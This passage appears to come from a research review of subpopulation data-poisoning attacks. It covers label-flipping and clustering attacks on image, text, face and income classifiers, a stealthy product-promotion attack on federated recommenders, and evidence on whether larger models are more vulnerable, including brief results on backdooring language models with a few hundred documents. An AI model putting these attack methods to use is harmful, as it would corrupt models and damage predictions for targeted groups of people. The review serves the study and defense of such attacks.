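| UTKFace | FeatureMatch | 84.6% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 19.2% |
| UTKFace | ClusterMatch | 84.6% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 55.6% | 33.5% |
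| CIFAR-10 | ClusterMatch | 80.3% | 23.6% | 34.8% | 53.5% | 48.0% |
| IMDB | ClusterMatch | 88.9% | 3.8% | 4.9% | 20.3% | 6.1% |

All the figures in the table are target damage except the clean accuracies. At α = 2, ClusterMatch did more damage to the worst-hit group than FeatureMatch on both datasets where the researchers tried both methods. Target damage was 66.7% with ClusterMatch and 25.0% with FeatureMatch on UCI Adult, and 55.6% and 40.0% respectively on UTKFace. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that ClusterMatch is "nearly always more effective".

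The evidence for clustering's advantage is good on UCI Adult but weaker on UTKFace. At α = 1, the worst five clusters of faces lost an average of 13.2% and the worst five annotated groups 14.0%, so clustering had no advantage until the attacker added more poison. The comparison also favours clustering because the researchers made 100 clusters, while five racial categories and four age bands give at most 20 annotated groups. The worst of 100 noisy results will tend to look worse than the worst of 20. This objection does not apply to UCI Adult in the 2019 version, where Jagielski and colleagues compared 31 clusters with 35 annotated groups and clustering still often did twice the damage.

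The figures for the worst groups are also unreliable because more poison sometimes did less damage. The worst annotated group on UCI Adult lost 46.7% at α = 1 but only 25.0% at α = 2. Jagielski and colleagues attribute such reversals to the training of neural networks, whose loss has many low points, so a small change in the data can lead to quite a different model. With models whose loss has a single low point, damage always rose with α.

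Small test groups are another likely cause. On UCI Adult, the researchers kept only groups of 10 to 100 records, because smaller groups could not support conclusions and larger ones would have needed more poison to attack. The 2019 version used 7,841 training records and 7,692 test records, so a group had about as many members in one set as in the other. Among the most damaged groups, the median size was 39 training records and the minimum was 11. One changed prediction therefore moved the result by about 2.6 percentage points in the median group and about 9 in the smallest. Several of the worst-group figures in the table also match simple fractions (40.0% is two in five, 55.6% is five in nine, 66.7% is two in three), which suggests that those groups had very few test records.

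Picking out the worst-hit group makes the problem worse, because it favours groups in which chance has exaggerated the damage. In the most extreme case from 2019, accuracy on a cluster of 47 fell from 100% to 7.74% after the attack added 78 poisoned records, less than 1% of the training set. The poisoning ratio in that case was about 1.7, while at a ratio of 2 the highest target damage on any cluster was 66.7%. These results are good evidence that a small attack can ruin a model's accuracy on some clusters, but they don't give a precise estimate of the damage.

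The CIFAR-10 results are more dependable. The most damaged clusters had about 127 training images on average, corresponding to about 50 test images. The average damage to the worst five clusters is close to the damage to the worst one. At α = 2, the attacker would add about 250 images, or 1% of the training data. The film reviews were the hardest to attack. The worst cluster lost less than 5% until α reached 2, although the researchers tested only a sample of the clusters because BERT is slow to train.

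### How much damage reached other inputs

At α = 1, average collateral damage from the attacks on the five worst clusters was 1.4% on both CIFAR-10 and UCI Adult, 0.3% on UTKFace and −0.29% on IMDB. On IMDB, then, accuracy outside the attacked clusters rose slightly. Adding wrong labels is unlikely to have caused this, so the figures probably include some variation between training runs.

On CIFAR-10, each of the five worst clusters contained about 48 of the 10,000 test images, and average target damage was 32.7%, so an attack added about 16 errors inside the cluster. Damage outside the cluster was only 1.4%, but it applied to almost the entire test set and amounted to about 139 additional errors. Images in the cluster were far more likely to be affected, but most of the additional errors fell on other images. If the poison caused all 139, the attack was much less contained than the two percentages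 suggest.

In the 2019 experiments, attacks on clusters did not cause less collateral damage than attacks on annotated groups, even though clusters should separate more cleanly from the rest of the data. Collateral damage reached 3.1% for the most damaged cluster and 0.9% for the most damaged annotated group. ClusterMatch did more harm than the attack on annotated groups, inside and outside the target.

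### Which layer gives the most vulnerable clusters

Jagielski and colleagues compared six layers of the small CIFAR-10 network, including the raw input, to find out which representation an attacker should cluster. For each layer, they reduced the representations to ten numbers, made 100 clusters and attacked them with label flipping. Average target damage for the five worst-hit clusters rose almost steadily through the network, from 18.7% with raw inputs to 32.7% with the last layer, which they used in their remaining experiments.

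The researchers take this to mean that the representations most useful to the model are also the most useful to an attacker. The network makes its prediction from the last layer. If two images have nearly the same representation there, the network can hardly give them different labels, so a wrong label on one will usually carry over to the other. Two images with similar pixels may have very different representations in the last layer, and poisoning one then has less effect on the other.

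The 18.7% from raw pixels shows that an attacker can do some harm without a substitute model. But the 32.7% comes from a substitute with the same architecture as the victim, which is the best case for the attacker. Damage was much lower when the researchers took the clusters from a different network.

### What happened to demographic groups

FeatureMatch attacks on demographic groups show most directly how the attack could affect people. On UCI Adult at α = 2, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. The most vulnerable group on UTKFace was one age band of people the dataset classifies as Latino or Middle Eastern. Accuracy for that group fell from 100% to 60%, and accuracy for white people aged 30 to 45 fell by 15.2 percentage points.

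These groups were also small. If the group of Black women had 40 test records, the 15-point fall amounts to about six additional errors. For the UTKFace group, damage was 40.0% at all three poisoning ratios, which would be unlikely in a large group but not in a group of five or ten photographs. The difference between 40 and 15 percentage points is therefore weak evidence that one ethnic group was more vulnerable to the attack than another.

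It is more surprising that the UTKFace attack worked at all, because the model's task was to recognise gender and nobody gave it the age and race annotations. It still misclassified new photographs from the targeted group, so it must have picked out something those faces had in common. Clustering can also find demographic groups without annotations. One UTKFace cluster consisted mainly of older white men, another of older women, and a third of bearded men or men with darker skin, though the clusters did not match these categories exactly.

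Errors caused by the attack do not always put people at a disadvantage. In the 2019 version, five of the six most vulnerable annotated groups were white men with little education, and the sixth was white women with the highest level of education. The poisoned model overestimated the men's incomes and underestimated the women's. A lender that relied on it might give some of the men loans they could not repay and refuse loans to some of the women who could repay them.

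Jagielski and colleagues see these errors as signs that the dataset was already biased in favour of white men and against women. But label flipping pushes predictions away from a group's usual label whether or not the data are biased. Men with little education presumably had mostly low incomes in the data, and women with the most education mostly high ones, so the attack would have pushed predictions towards high incomes for these men and low incomes for these women anyway.

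### Targeting user groups in a recommender system

In *Spattack* (2026), Yan, Hao and colleagues applied the same idea to recommender systems. They wanted to push a product, such as a health supplement, into the recommendations of one group of users, such as older people, while other users saw as little of it as possible. Success here means exposure to the product instead of a wrong label. (*Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (2025) describes a different attack on the same kind of system under the same name.)

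The attacks were on federated systems, in which users' records stay on their own devices. The model represents each user and each item by a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses the two embeddings to calculate how likely the user is to want the item. Each device trains on its owner's history and keeps the owner's embedding private. It sends the server only its proposed changes to the item embeddings and the shared parameters, and the server combines the proposals from many devices. An attacker who controls a few devices can send any changes without inventing a purchase history.

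Because user embeddings are private, the attacker has to guess what the target group looks like. In Spattack, the attacker starts with a set of items that suggest membership, such as medications and canes, and defines the target group as the users who have interacted with all of them. Each malicious device then works in two stages. In the approximation stage, it creates two sets of imaginary users, fitting one set to the chosen items and the other to random items. If u<sub>t</sub> is an imaginary member of the target group and u<sub>n</sub> an imaginary outsider, a penalty pushes them apart:

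$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max\big(0,\ \delta - \lVert u_t - u_n\rVert\big)^2$$

The penalty is zero when the two embeddings are at least δ apart. The device also adds similar items to the chosen set, because a few medications alone don't describe older people well.

In the promotion stage, the device calculates changes that would raise the product's score for the imaginary members and lower it for the imaginary outsiders. These aims can conflict, because real users in the two groups share many interests. Spattack therefore moves the product's embedding towards the embeddings of items associated with the group and adjusts the weight of each aim according to how high the product already ranks. The device then sends the result to the server as if it came from ordinary training.

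Yan and colleagues tested the attack on two sets of film ratings, ML-100K and ML-1M, and on data from the games platform Steam. They measured exposure as the share of a group's users whose top five or top ten recommendations included the promoted item, excluding users who had already interacted with it. Malicious users made up 0.1% of the total on ML-1M and 0.2% on the other two.

| Dataset | Target group, top 5 | Other users, top 5 | Target group, top 10 | Other users, top 10 |
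|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-100K | 100% | 6.3% | 100% | 38.4% |
| ML-1M | 100% | 3.8% | 100% | 12.3% |
| Steam | 100% | 6.3% | 100% | 57.7% |

Earlier attacks, which aim at all users, were much less selective. Of those that reached the whole target group on ML-1M, the most selective also put the item in the top five for 32.0% of other users. When Yan and colleagues removed all the refinements from their own attack, leaving only the two basic stages, the promoted item reached nobody in either group on ML-1M or Steam.

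On ML-100K, the 100% figures cover only 7 of the 943 users, because few people had rated all ten of the films that defined the target group. Among the other users, 6.3% is about 59 people and 38.4% is about 360. Even in the top-five results, the item therefore reached about eight times as many people outside the group as inside it. As with CIFAR-10, a low rate outside a small target group can affect more cases than complete success inside it.

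Recommendations remained about as good as before the attack. The usual test hides one item from each user's history and checks whether it appears in the top ten recommendations. On ML-1M, it did for 7.85% of users with the attack and 7.83% without it. On ML-100K, the figures were 8.17% with the attack and 8.48% without it. An operator who watched only this measure would have little reason to suspect an attack. In the most effective defense on the film data, the server took the median of the proposed changes instead of their average, but this made recommendations noticeably worse and stopped working once at least 1% of users were malicious.

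## The case that larger models are more vulnerable

Jagielski and colleagues also attacked larger models, and target damage was higher for the larger model on all three datasets where they compared two sizes. In October 2024, Gupta and colleagues generalised this observation. They argue that an accurate model has to memorise rare examples, that this makes each group's own training labels determine the model's predictions for that group, and that the effect is stronger in larger models. An attacker who corrupts most of a group's labels would then do more harm to a larger model.

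### Why accurate models memorise rare examples

The argument rests on a theory about ordinary, unpoisoned data. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) set out to explain why the most accurate models memorise outliers and wrong labels, although the usual advice is to prevent this by limiting a model's complexity. Image and text classifiers typically get 95% to 100% of their training examples right, even on tasks where they get only 50% to 80% of new examples right. Large training sets always contain some outliers and wrong labels, so a model that fits nearly all of its training examples must have memorised these too.

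Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, which don't have to be categories that a person would name. The class "bird", for example, contains many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky, and each combination of species and setting is a subpopulation. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare. The rare ones, known as the long tail, together make up a large part of the data. The theory assumes that a learner often can't predict well for a subpopulation until it has seen at least one example from it.

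Any training set will contain some subpopulations exactly once. Suppose a set of 50,000 bird photographs includes a single snowy owl in flight. Memorising its label will help if such pictures make up about one in 50,000 of all bird photographs, because the model will probably encounter more of them, but it is pointless if they make up one in a billion. One photograph isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the learner has to memorise the useless examples as well to avoid missing the useful ones.

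Feldman expresses the cost of not memorising as an inequality:

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} \;+\; \tau_1 \times (\text{once-seen examples that the model gets wrong})$$

The errors and the count are averages over many possible datasets. τ<sub>1</sub> is the average share of the data made up by a subpopulation that appears exactly once in the training set. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 examples, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Here τ<sub>1</sub> is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. The minimum error rate is about 15% with ten equally common classes, and a learner that did not fit these examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

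The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. If the only example of a subpopulation has a wrong label, there are no other examples to compare it with, and fitting the label is still the best choice as long as most labels are right. If the subpopulation has many other examples, their labels reveal the error, and memorising it can reduce accuracy. An attacker can therefore corrupt a model's predictions for a group with one false record if that record is the group's only example, but in a larger group the false records have to outweigh the correct ones.

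Strong differential privacy keeps a model from memorising individual labels, and its effect on accuracy gives an idea of how much is lost when memorisation is suppressed. Feldman cites work by Papernot and colleagues in which this kind of training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Such losses can be larger for less frequent groups. If Gupta and colleagues are right, a developer who avoids large models to protect rare groups from poisoning may serve those groups worse when nobody is attacking.

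### Evidence from image datasets

How far such theoretical results carry over to typical datasets is unclear, according to a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025). The main test on real data came from Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They scored how strongly a learning method memorises training example i as

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ in the training data}] - \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

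where h is the trained model and the probabilities reflect the randomness of training. If models label a photograph correctly 90% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time otherwise, its score is 0.7. Replacing x<sub>i</sub> and y<sub>i</sub> inside the two probabilities with a test example gives the influence of training example i on that test example.

Feldman and Zhang trained each model on a random 70% of the data, because leaving out one example at a time would have taken millions of training runs. They trained 2,000 models for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 for each of two smaller datasets. Each ImageNet photograph was in the training data of about 1,400 models and absent from the other 600 or so, which let them compare the two groups of models.

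About 32% of ImageNet's training examples had a memorisation score of 0.3 or higher. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points when the same number of examples were removed at random. The examples with the highest scores were a mixture of unusual photographs and mislabelled ones, as the theory predicts. Memorisation mattered much less on MNIST, where the images vary little and each class has many examples.

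Feldman and Zhang's pairs of photographs are more relevant to poisoning. In each pair, a memorised training photograph noticeably raised accuracy on one test photograph of the same class. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test photographs, or 2.92% of the test set. Of those test photographs, 1,298 depended strongly on only one training photograph. In most pairs, the two pictures visibly resembled each other. If one correct label can determine how a model classifies a similar new picture, a wrong label could presumably do the same. But the pairs cover only a small part of the test set, and the researchers did not plant any wrong labels.

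They also did not set out to compare small models with large ones. They tried several network architectures on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and these tended to memorise the same examples.

### From memorisation to a majority vote

Gupta and colleagues use local dependence to connect memorisation, which concerns single examples, to the attack, which targets groups. A learner is locally dependent if its prediction for a point depends only on the training data from that point's subpopulation. In the formal version by Jagielski and colleagues, the learner is given each input's subpopulation and assigns all inputs in a subpopulation the same label, based only on the training labels in that subpopulation. Feldman uses a weaker assumption, which he calls coupling, that a learner's predictions for two members of the same subpopulation tend to agree.

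If a fully locally dependent learner also makes as few mistakes as possible on its training data, it has to give each group the majority label. One group in the experiments of Gupta and colleagues consists of 314 online comments that mention Buddhists and that annotators rated non-toxic. If an attacker flips 157 of the labels, the group is tied. Flipping one more leaves 158 "toxic" labels and 156 "non-toxic" ones, so the learner now makes fewer training mistakes by calling the whole group toxic. It also calls every new comment in the group toxic, and target damage jumps from zero to the highest possible value. The 158 flipped labels are 0.06% of the 269,037 in the training set.

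The exact threshold depends on which comments the learner treats as a group. The model is given a comment's words but not its annotations, and the training set also contains 40 toxic comments that mention Buddhists. An attacker would need only 138 flips if the learner treated all 354 comments as one group, because the 40 toxic ones already have the attacker's label.

Local dependence protects a learner from scattered errors. Suppose a training set has 100 groups of 100 records each, all correctly labeled. If an attacker flips 1,000 labels, spread evenly, each group has 10 wrong labels and 90 right ones, and a fully local learner still gets everything right. But if the attacker flips just 51 labels in one group, the learner gets that whole group wrong. Jagielski and colleagues base their formal model partly on work by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, who studied this kind of learner because it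 resists label noise.

A comparison in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) fits this reasoning. Flipping 20% of the labels on MNIST, without targeting any group, lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a linear classifier, by 7 percentage points. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and can fit much more complicated patterns, never lost more than 0.75 points. The more flexible model was therefore more robust to this kind of poisoning, but Gupta and colleagues' case is about wrong labels that the attacker concentrates in one group.

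### Theorem 1 and what it leaves out

Gupta and colleagues state the majority argument as a theorem. Let γ be the share of all data that belongs to the target group, so that a training set of n examples contains about γn members of it. According to Theorem 1, flipping 2γn labels in the group changes the prediction of a fully locally dependent learner with a probability of at least

$$1 - e^{-9\gamma n/5}$$

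For a group with 314 expected members, this probability is practically 1.

The stated number of flips is impossible, because 2γn is 628 and the group has only about 314 labels to flip. The proof only requires flipping more than half the group's labels, and the researchers choose 2γn to allow for chance variation in the group's size. But 2γn flips would be too few only if the group were more than four times its expected size. A group with 314 expected members will nearly always have between 260 and 370, so 186 flips would almost always be enough. The larger figure resembles one in an earlier theorem by Jagielski and colleagues, in which the attacker adds records and can add more than the group contains. The error overstates how many flips the attack needs but doesn't affect the conclusion.

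A bigger limitation is that the theorem assumes full local dependence. The number of parameters appears in neither its statement nor its proof. Jagielski and colleagues list k-nearest neighbours among the locally dependent learners. It classifies an input by majority vote among the k most similar training examples and has no trainable parameters, yet the theorem applies to it as much as to a network with billions of them.

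The theorem also implies that small groups should take the fewest poisoned labels to attack, because the attacker needs just over half the labels in a group of any size. This did not happen in the experiments.

### Where model size enters the argument

Gupta and colleagues connect the theorem to model size informally. They note that many kinds of learner have shown local dependence, including neural networks in some settings. They also note that large networks rely on memorising individual examples, and that memorisation increases with model size, especially for unusual examples. This suggests to them that larger models depend more on each group's own data and are therefore more vulnerable to subpopulation poisoning.

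Memorisation does increase with size, as the experiments with the GPT-Neo language models showed. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), larger language models also reproduced more training passages. Passages that were neither heavily repeated in the training data nor easy to predict made up 4.49% of those memorised by a model with 70 million parameters and 11.34% of those memorised by one with 12 billion. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) compared models that generate data by removing noise. A model with layers 4,096 units wide memorised more than 95% of its training examples within 4,000 passes through the data, while one with layers 256 units wide had memorised barely 10% after 100,000 passes.

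The evidence is mixed on whether extra capacity goes mainly to unusual examples. The language-model result supports this idea, but the diffusion models tended to reproduce typical examples. Both studies measured whether a model could reproduce its training data, which is different from memorising a label.

Even if larger models memorise more labels, they don't necessarily show local dependence. If they memorised each poisoned record without extending the wrong label to the rest of the group, they would be safer than small models. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

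### The first comparison of small and large models

Jagielski and colleagues compared small and large models in their original work. For UTKFace and IMDB, they used VGG-16 and BERT, respectively, at both sizes, but trained only the last part of the small version and every layer of the large one. For CIFAR-10, they replaced the small network with a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the averages for the five worst-hit clusters at α = 1.

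| Dataset | Target damage, small model | Target damage, large model | Collateral damage, small model | Collateral damage, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 13.2% | 38.5% | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| IMDB | 2.9% | 12.9% | −0.29% | 0.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.7% | 61.6% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

At α = 1, target damage was nearly twice as high for the large model as for the small one on CIFAR-10, almost three times as high on UTKFace and more than four times as high on IMDB. The large models also did worse at α = 0.5 and α = 2 on all three datasets. At α = 2, the gap narrowed on UTKFace (33.5% for the small model, 43.2% for the large) and widened on IMDB (6.1% and 30.3%). On CIFAR-10, doubling the poison from α = 1 to α = 2 raised damage to the small model from 32.7% to 48.0% but hardly changed damage to the large one, which reached 62.7%, so the large model seems to have reached its limit with less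 poison.

Part of the difference could come from the large models being more accurate before the attack, so their accuracy had further to fall. On UTKFace, for example, their clean accuracy was about 12 points higher than the small models' (96.3% against 84.6%), while their target damage was about 25 points higher.

Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more "subpopulation-specific decision boundaries". The CIFAR-10 results support this, since the large model took much more damage inside the targeted clusters and no more outside them. The UTKFace results don't support it, since damage outside the clusters also rose with model size, and by a larger factor than damage inside them.

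An experiment by Feldman and Zhang suggests why training every layer might matter. To save computing time, they retrained only the last layer of a trained network on each random subset of the data, but this method completely failed to detect memorised examples. They concluded that most memorisation happens in the deeper layers. Only the last layer of the small face model was trained, so the model may have had little ability to memorise anything.

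Still, the comparison changed more than the number of trainable parameters. The clusters came from each architecture's own representations, so the attacks on the small and large models targeted different groups. When the attacker took the clusters from another network, ResNet-50, the five worst-hit clusters on the large CIFAR-10 model lost an average of only 15.7% at α = 1, less than half the damage to the small model.

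### The 2024 experiments

Gupta and colleagues first illustrate the mechanism with artificial data. They scattered clusters of points around two class centres on a plane, randomly mislabelled some points, and then poisoned one cluster at α = 2. The line drawn by logistic regression hardly moved, because nearby clusters with correct labels kept it in place. A network with two layers and 300 nodes bent its boundary around the poisoned cluster. This effect is easiest to produce with compact, clearly separate clusters in two dimensions, and real groups may be much more mixed.

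The main experiments used real data and groups defined by annotations. Within each dataset, every model faced attacks on the same groups, which improves on the 2021 comparison.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Groups | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | Is this person's income above $50,000? | 32,561 | 63, by ethnicity, gender and education | Logistic regression and feed-forward networks of several sizes |
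| CivilComments | Is this online comment toxic? | 269,037 | 32, by toxicity and by the people or religion mentioned | BERT Tiny, BERT Small, BERT Medium, DistilBERT |
| CelebA | Is this celebrity a man or a woman? | 162,770 | 9, by age, hair colour, skin tone, beard and build | ResNet18, ResNet50, ResNet101 |

The three ResNets are image-recognition networks with 11, 26 and 45 million trainable parameters. The attacker flipped existing labels at α = 1 and α = 2 on all three datasets, and also at α = 4 on CelebA.

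The researchers count 1,626 poisoning runs, but that number seems to include runs at α = 0, which have no poison. If they used six models on Adult, there are exactly 1,626 combinations of group, model and ratio, including α = 0, and 1,093 of them involve poisoned labels. Even 1,093 is far more attacks than in the earlier study.

Target damage, averaged across groups, was higher for larger models. At α = 2, it was 89% higher for the largest model than for the smallest on Adult, 45% higher on CivilComments and 22% higher on CelebA. At α = 1, the differences were 82%, 27% and 0%. These percentages are relative, so if the smallest CivilComments model had lost 20 percentage points on an average group, a 45% higher loss would be 29 points.

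The larger models usually ended up with lower accuracy too, so their higher damage did not simply reflect a better start. After the attack at α = 2, DistilBERT was less accurate than BERT Tiny on 21 of the 32 CivilComments groups. On the other 11, roughly a third, it did at least as well. The largest CelebA model was less accurate than the smallest on six groups out of eight. (The appendix lists nine groups for CelebA, and the main text counts eight.)

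The dataset mattered at least as much as the model. For a group that made up 3% of the training data, target damage to the largest model reached about 80% on Adult, 35% on CivilComments and 25% on CelebA. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on how easily a model can recognise the group. In Adult, the group annotations are columns in the data. In CivilComments, a few words identify the group, while in CelebA the model must infer hair colour or age from the pixels.

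### Small, medium and large groups

Differences between models depended strongly on group size. The contrast was clearest for the 314 non-toxic comments that mention Buddhists, where target damage at α = 2 was 2% for BERT Tiny and 82% for BERT Medium. If the group was equally common in the test set, it had about 156 test comments, so the attack caused about 3 more errors for BERT Tiny and about 128 more for BERT Medium.

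At this ratio, the attacker flipped 209 of the 314 labels, and a fully local learner would have misclassified every new comment in the group. BERT Medium came close to doing so, while BERT Tiny behaved almost as if the labels were clean. This is the study's strongest evidence that larger models are more vulnerable. Even here, damage did not simply increase with size, since DistilBERT is larger than BERT Medium but was not damaged more. The average for all four models was 48%, so DistilBERT and BERT Small together averaged about 54%.

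Gupta and colleagues found large differences between models on most medium-sized groups in CivilComments. On CelebA, the models also differed most on medium-sized groups, but the trend with model size was less clear, and the researchers caution that there were few such groups.

Every model lost accuracy on large groups. At α = 2, the gap between models shrank to 2% on CivilComments and 1% on CelebA. Gupta and colleagues explain that the poison then makes up so much of the dataset that even a simple model has to fit it. The largest CelebA group contains 60,026 photographs, 37% of the training set, and an attacker would have to flip about 40,000 labels to reach α = 2. An attack that large is closer to an availability attack than to a stealthy attack on one group.

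Attacks on the smallest groups mostly failed, with average target damage of 4% on CivilComments and 9% on CelebA, even at the higher poisoning ratios. Gupta and colleagues conclude that attacks on small annotated groups appear infeasible because the model does not extend the wrong label to the rest of the group. This contradicts full local dependence, under which the model's labels for a group of 40 should switch as easily as those for a group of 4,000.

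The threshold isn't a fixed share of the data either. The smallest CelebA group, at 226 photographs, is 0.14% of its training set, and the 314 comments that separated the BERT models are 0.12% of theirs. The group's visibility may also matter, since the word "Buddhist" is easier to pick out than a combination of hair, age, skin and build.

The apparent resistance on CivilComments has another possible explanation. The five smallest groups in the experiment, with 29 to 126 comments each, contain only toxic comments, while most comments about the same people or religion are non-toxic. Clean models may already have missed many of these toxic comments. The groups would then have had little accuracy to lose, so their low scores would not show that a model had resisted the poison.

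Gupta and colleagues conclude by warning that more complex models are especially vulnerable to attacks on underrepresented subpopulations. Their results for medium-sized groups support this, since 314 comments out of 269,037 are a small minority, but their results for the smallest groups contradict it. The warning is accurate only for groups that are rare in the dataset but large enough for a model to learn as a group.

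The abstract also claims that attacks on smaller, recognisable subgroups often go undetected by the models. The study did not test any detection method, and a classifier of this kind does not check its training data for poison. In the experiments, attacks on the smallest groups mostly failed.

### Related evidence

No one appears to have published a direct replication of these experiments by October 2026. The closest evidence comes from other attacks. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), researchers planted backdoors in models that learn to match images with text. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters, sometimes worked at 5 million, and worked strongly and consistently at 30 million. This shows that size can make poisoning easier, but because the backdoors relied on a trigger, it doesn't show that the poison spreads through a natural group.

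*The poison of dimensionality* (2024) contains a theorem in which the number of parameters does appear. It covers linear models trained with a safeguard that limits how far outlying records can pull each training step. If honest contributors supply H records and attackers supply P, the attackers can still turn the model into any other linear model they like once the number of parameters D satisfies, roughly,

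$$D \ge 169\left(\frac{H}{P}\right)^2$$

According to the theorem, an attacker who adds one poisoned record for every hundred honest ones can control the whole model once it has about 1.7 million parameters. With one for every thousand, the model needs about 169 million, so a larger model can be controlled with a smaller share of poison. The proof assumes that the honest data spread out equally in every direction, which real data rarely do. The attacker could use this control to choose a model that fails on only one group, but the theorem does not show that flipping labels within that group would produce such a model.

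Results for language models support this case less. *PoisonForge* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and vulnerability among models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

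## The case that the data decides which subpopulations are vulnerable

Gupta and colleagues attacked the same groups in models of different sizes. A year earlier, in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) had used one simple kind of model and attacked thousands of groups in more than 1,400 datasets. Within a single dataset, some groups took several times more poison to attack than others. The number of parameters was the same for every group, so it can't explain the difference, which must come from the data and the group's position within it.

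The model was a linear support vector machine (SVM). It labels an input x as +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x + b, where the weights w and the offset b are its parameters. With two features, it divides the data with a straight line. Training minimises the hinge loss,

$$\max\big(0,\ 1 - y\,(w \cdot x + b)\big)$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The hinge loss is zero for points well on the correct side of the line, and it grows steadily the further a point lies on the wrong side. This loss has no false low points in which training could get stuck, so chance matters much less than it does with neural networks.

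### Attack difficulty

Rose and colleagues fixed the amount of harm and measured how much poison was needed to cause it. They defined attack difficulty as the smallest number of poisoned points that makes the model misclassify at least half of the group, divided by the number of points in the clean training set. If 100 poisoned points are enough for a clean training set of 2,000, the difficulty is 5%. The researchers had first required the whole group to be misclassified, but a few outliers often determined the result. They left out "trivial" groups, in which the clean model already made enough mistakes to meet the attacker's goal.

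Nobody knows the smallest number of poisoned points needed to attack a given group, so the researchers had to estimate it. They used the strongest attacks available because a weak attack would make groups look safer than they are.

### Steering training towards a target model

Their main tool came from Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*. The attacker first chooses a target model, which gets the group wrong, and then builds up poison that makes training produce something close to it:

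1. Train a model on the clean data and any poison added so far.
2. Find the input and label for which this model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most.
3. Add that point to the poison and start again.

Each new point fits the target model much better than it fits the current model, so retraining moves the current model towards the target. For convex losses such as the hinge loss, Suya and colleagues proved that the gap between the two models keeps shrinking as the attacker adds points.

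This attacker knows all the clean data and the training procedure, and can invent any input with any label. That makes it much more powerful than the attacker in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, who never sees the training set. In a test on clusters from UCI Adult, the attack reduced accuracy on each cluster to 0% with between 1,179 and 1,649 poisoned points. The same number of points with flipped labels left accuracy between 2.8% and 31.4%.

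The number of poison points an attack needs depends heavily on the target model. In one example from Rose and colleagues, with the same group and training data, the attack needed 87 points with a well-chosen target and 647 with a poor one. They therefore tried targets with error rates on the group from 50% to 100%, and preferred those with the lowest loss on the clean data. They then repeated the attack using the models from the first round as targets, and also tried a rival method, which never did better. They measure a group's difficulty by the best result from all these attempts, which a future attack might still improve on.

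### Artificial datasets

For the first study, the researchers generated clouds of points on a plane, one cloud for each label. They used 13 distances between the centres of the clouds and 11 levels of label noise (the share of points with random labels). They generated ten datasets for each combination, 1,430 in total. A clustering program divided each dataset into 16 clusters, and the points labelled −1 in each cluster formed a group. Of the 21,908 groups, 9,591 were trivial, which left 12,317 to attack.

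When the clouds lay close together or the labels were noisy, nearly all groups were easy to attack. In one poorly separated dataset, attacking the hardest group took 70 poisoned points for 2,000 clean ones, or 3.5%. Groups differed much more in well-separated datasets. In the well-separated dataset that Rose and colleagues illustrate, the poison needed for the groups shown ranged from just over 5% to just under 36% of the training set.

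An earlier interactive article by the same researchers, *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* (2022), helps explain both results. In its noisiest example, every label is random, and the clean model gives all points the slightly more common label. The clean data provide almost no evidence for any particular line, so a little poison can move the model's decision boundary. But that model was useless before the attack, so its vulnerability would hardly matter in practice.

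In well-separated data, the group's position matters most. A group at the edge of a cloud of points is easy to attack because the classifier's line can tilt to misclassify it while keeping most other points on the correct side. A group in the middle is hard to attack because any line that misclassifies it also misclassifies many of its neighbours. Attacking one such group in the interactive article took more than 800 poisoned points.

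### Loss difference as a predictor

Rose and colleagues tested four properties of a group that might predict its attack difficulty: its size, the clean model's accuracy on it, the clean model's loss on it, and the loss difference. Only the loss difference correlated strongly with difficulty. It compares two models on the clean training data:

$$\Delta = L(\theta_p) - L(\theta_c)$$

Here L is the total loss on the clean data and θ<sub>c</sub> is the clean model. Of the models the researchers found that misclassify at least half of the group, θ<sub>p</sub> is the one with the lowest clean loss. If Δ is small, a model can get the group wrong and still fit the rest of the data almost as well as θ<sub>c</sub> does. If Δ is large, every model they found that gets the group wrong fits the clean data much worse.

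A lower bound proved by Suya and colleagues shows why this should matter. Leaving aside the penalty on large weights, a simple case of it is

$$\text{poisoned points needed} \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{M}$$

where M is the most by which a single point's loss under the clean model can exceed its loss under the target. Training selects the model with the lowest total loss. The clean data favour the clean model by Δ, and each poisoned point can favour the target by at most M. Suppose that Δ is 300 and M is 2 in a training set of 2,000 points. The attacker then needs at least 150 poisoned points, so reaching this target takes poison equal to at least 7.5% of the training set.

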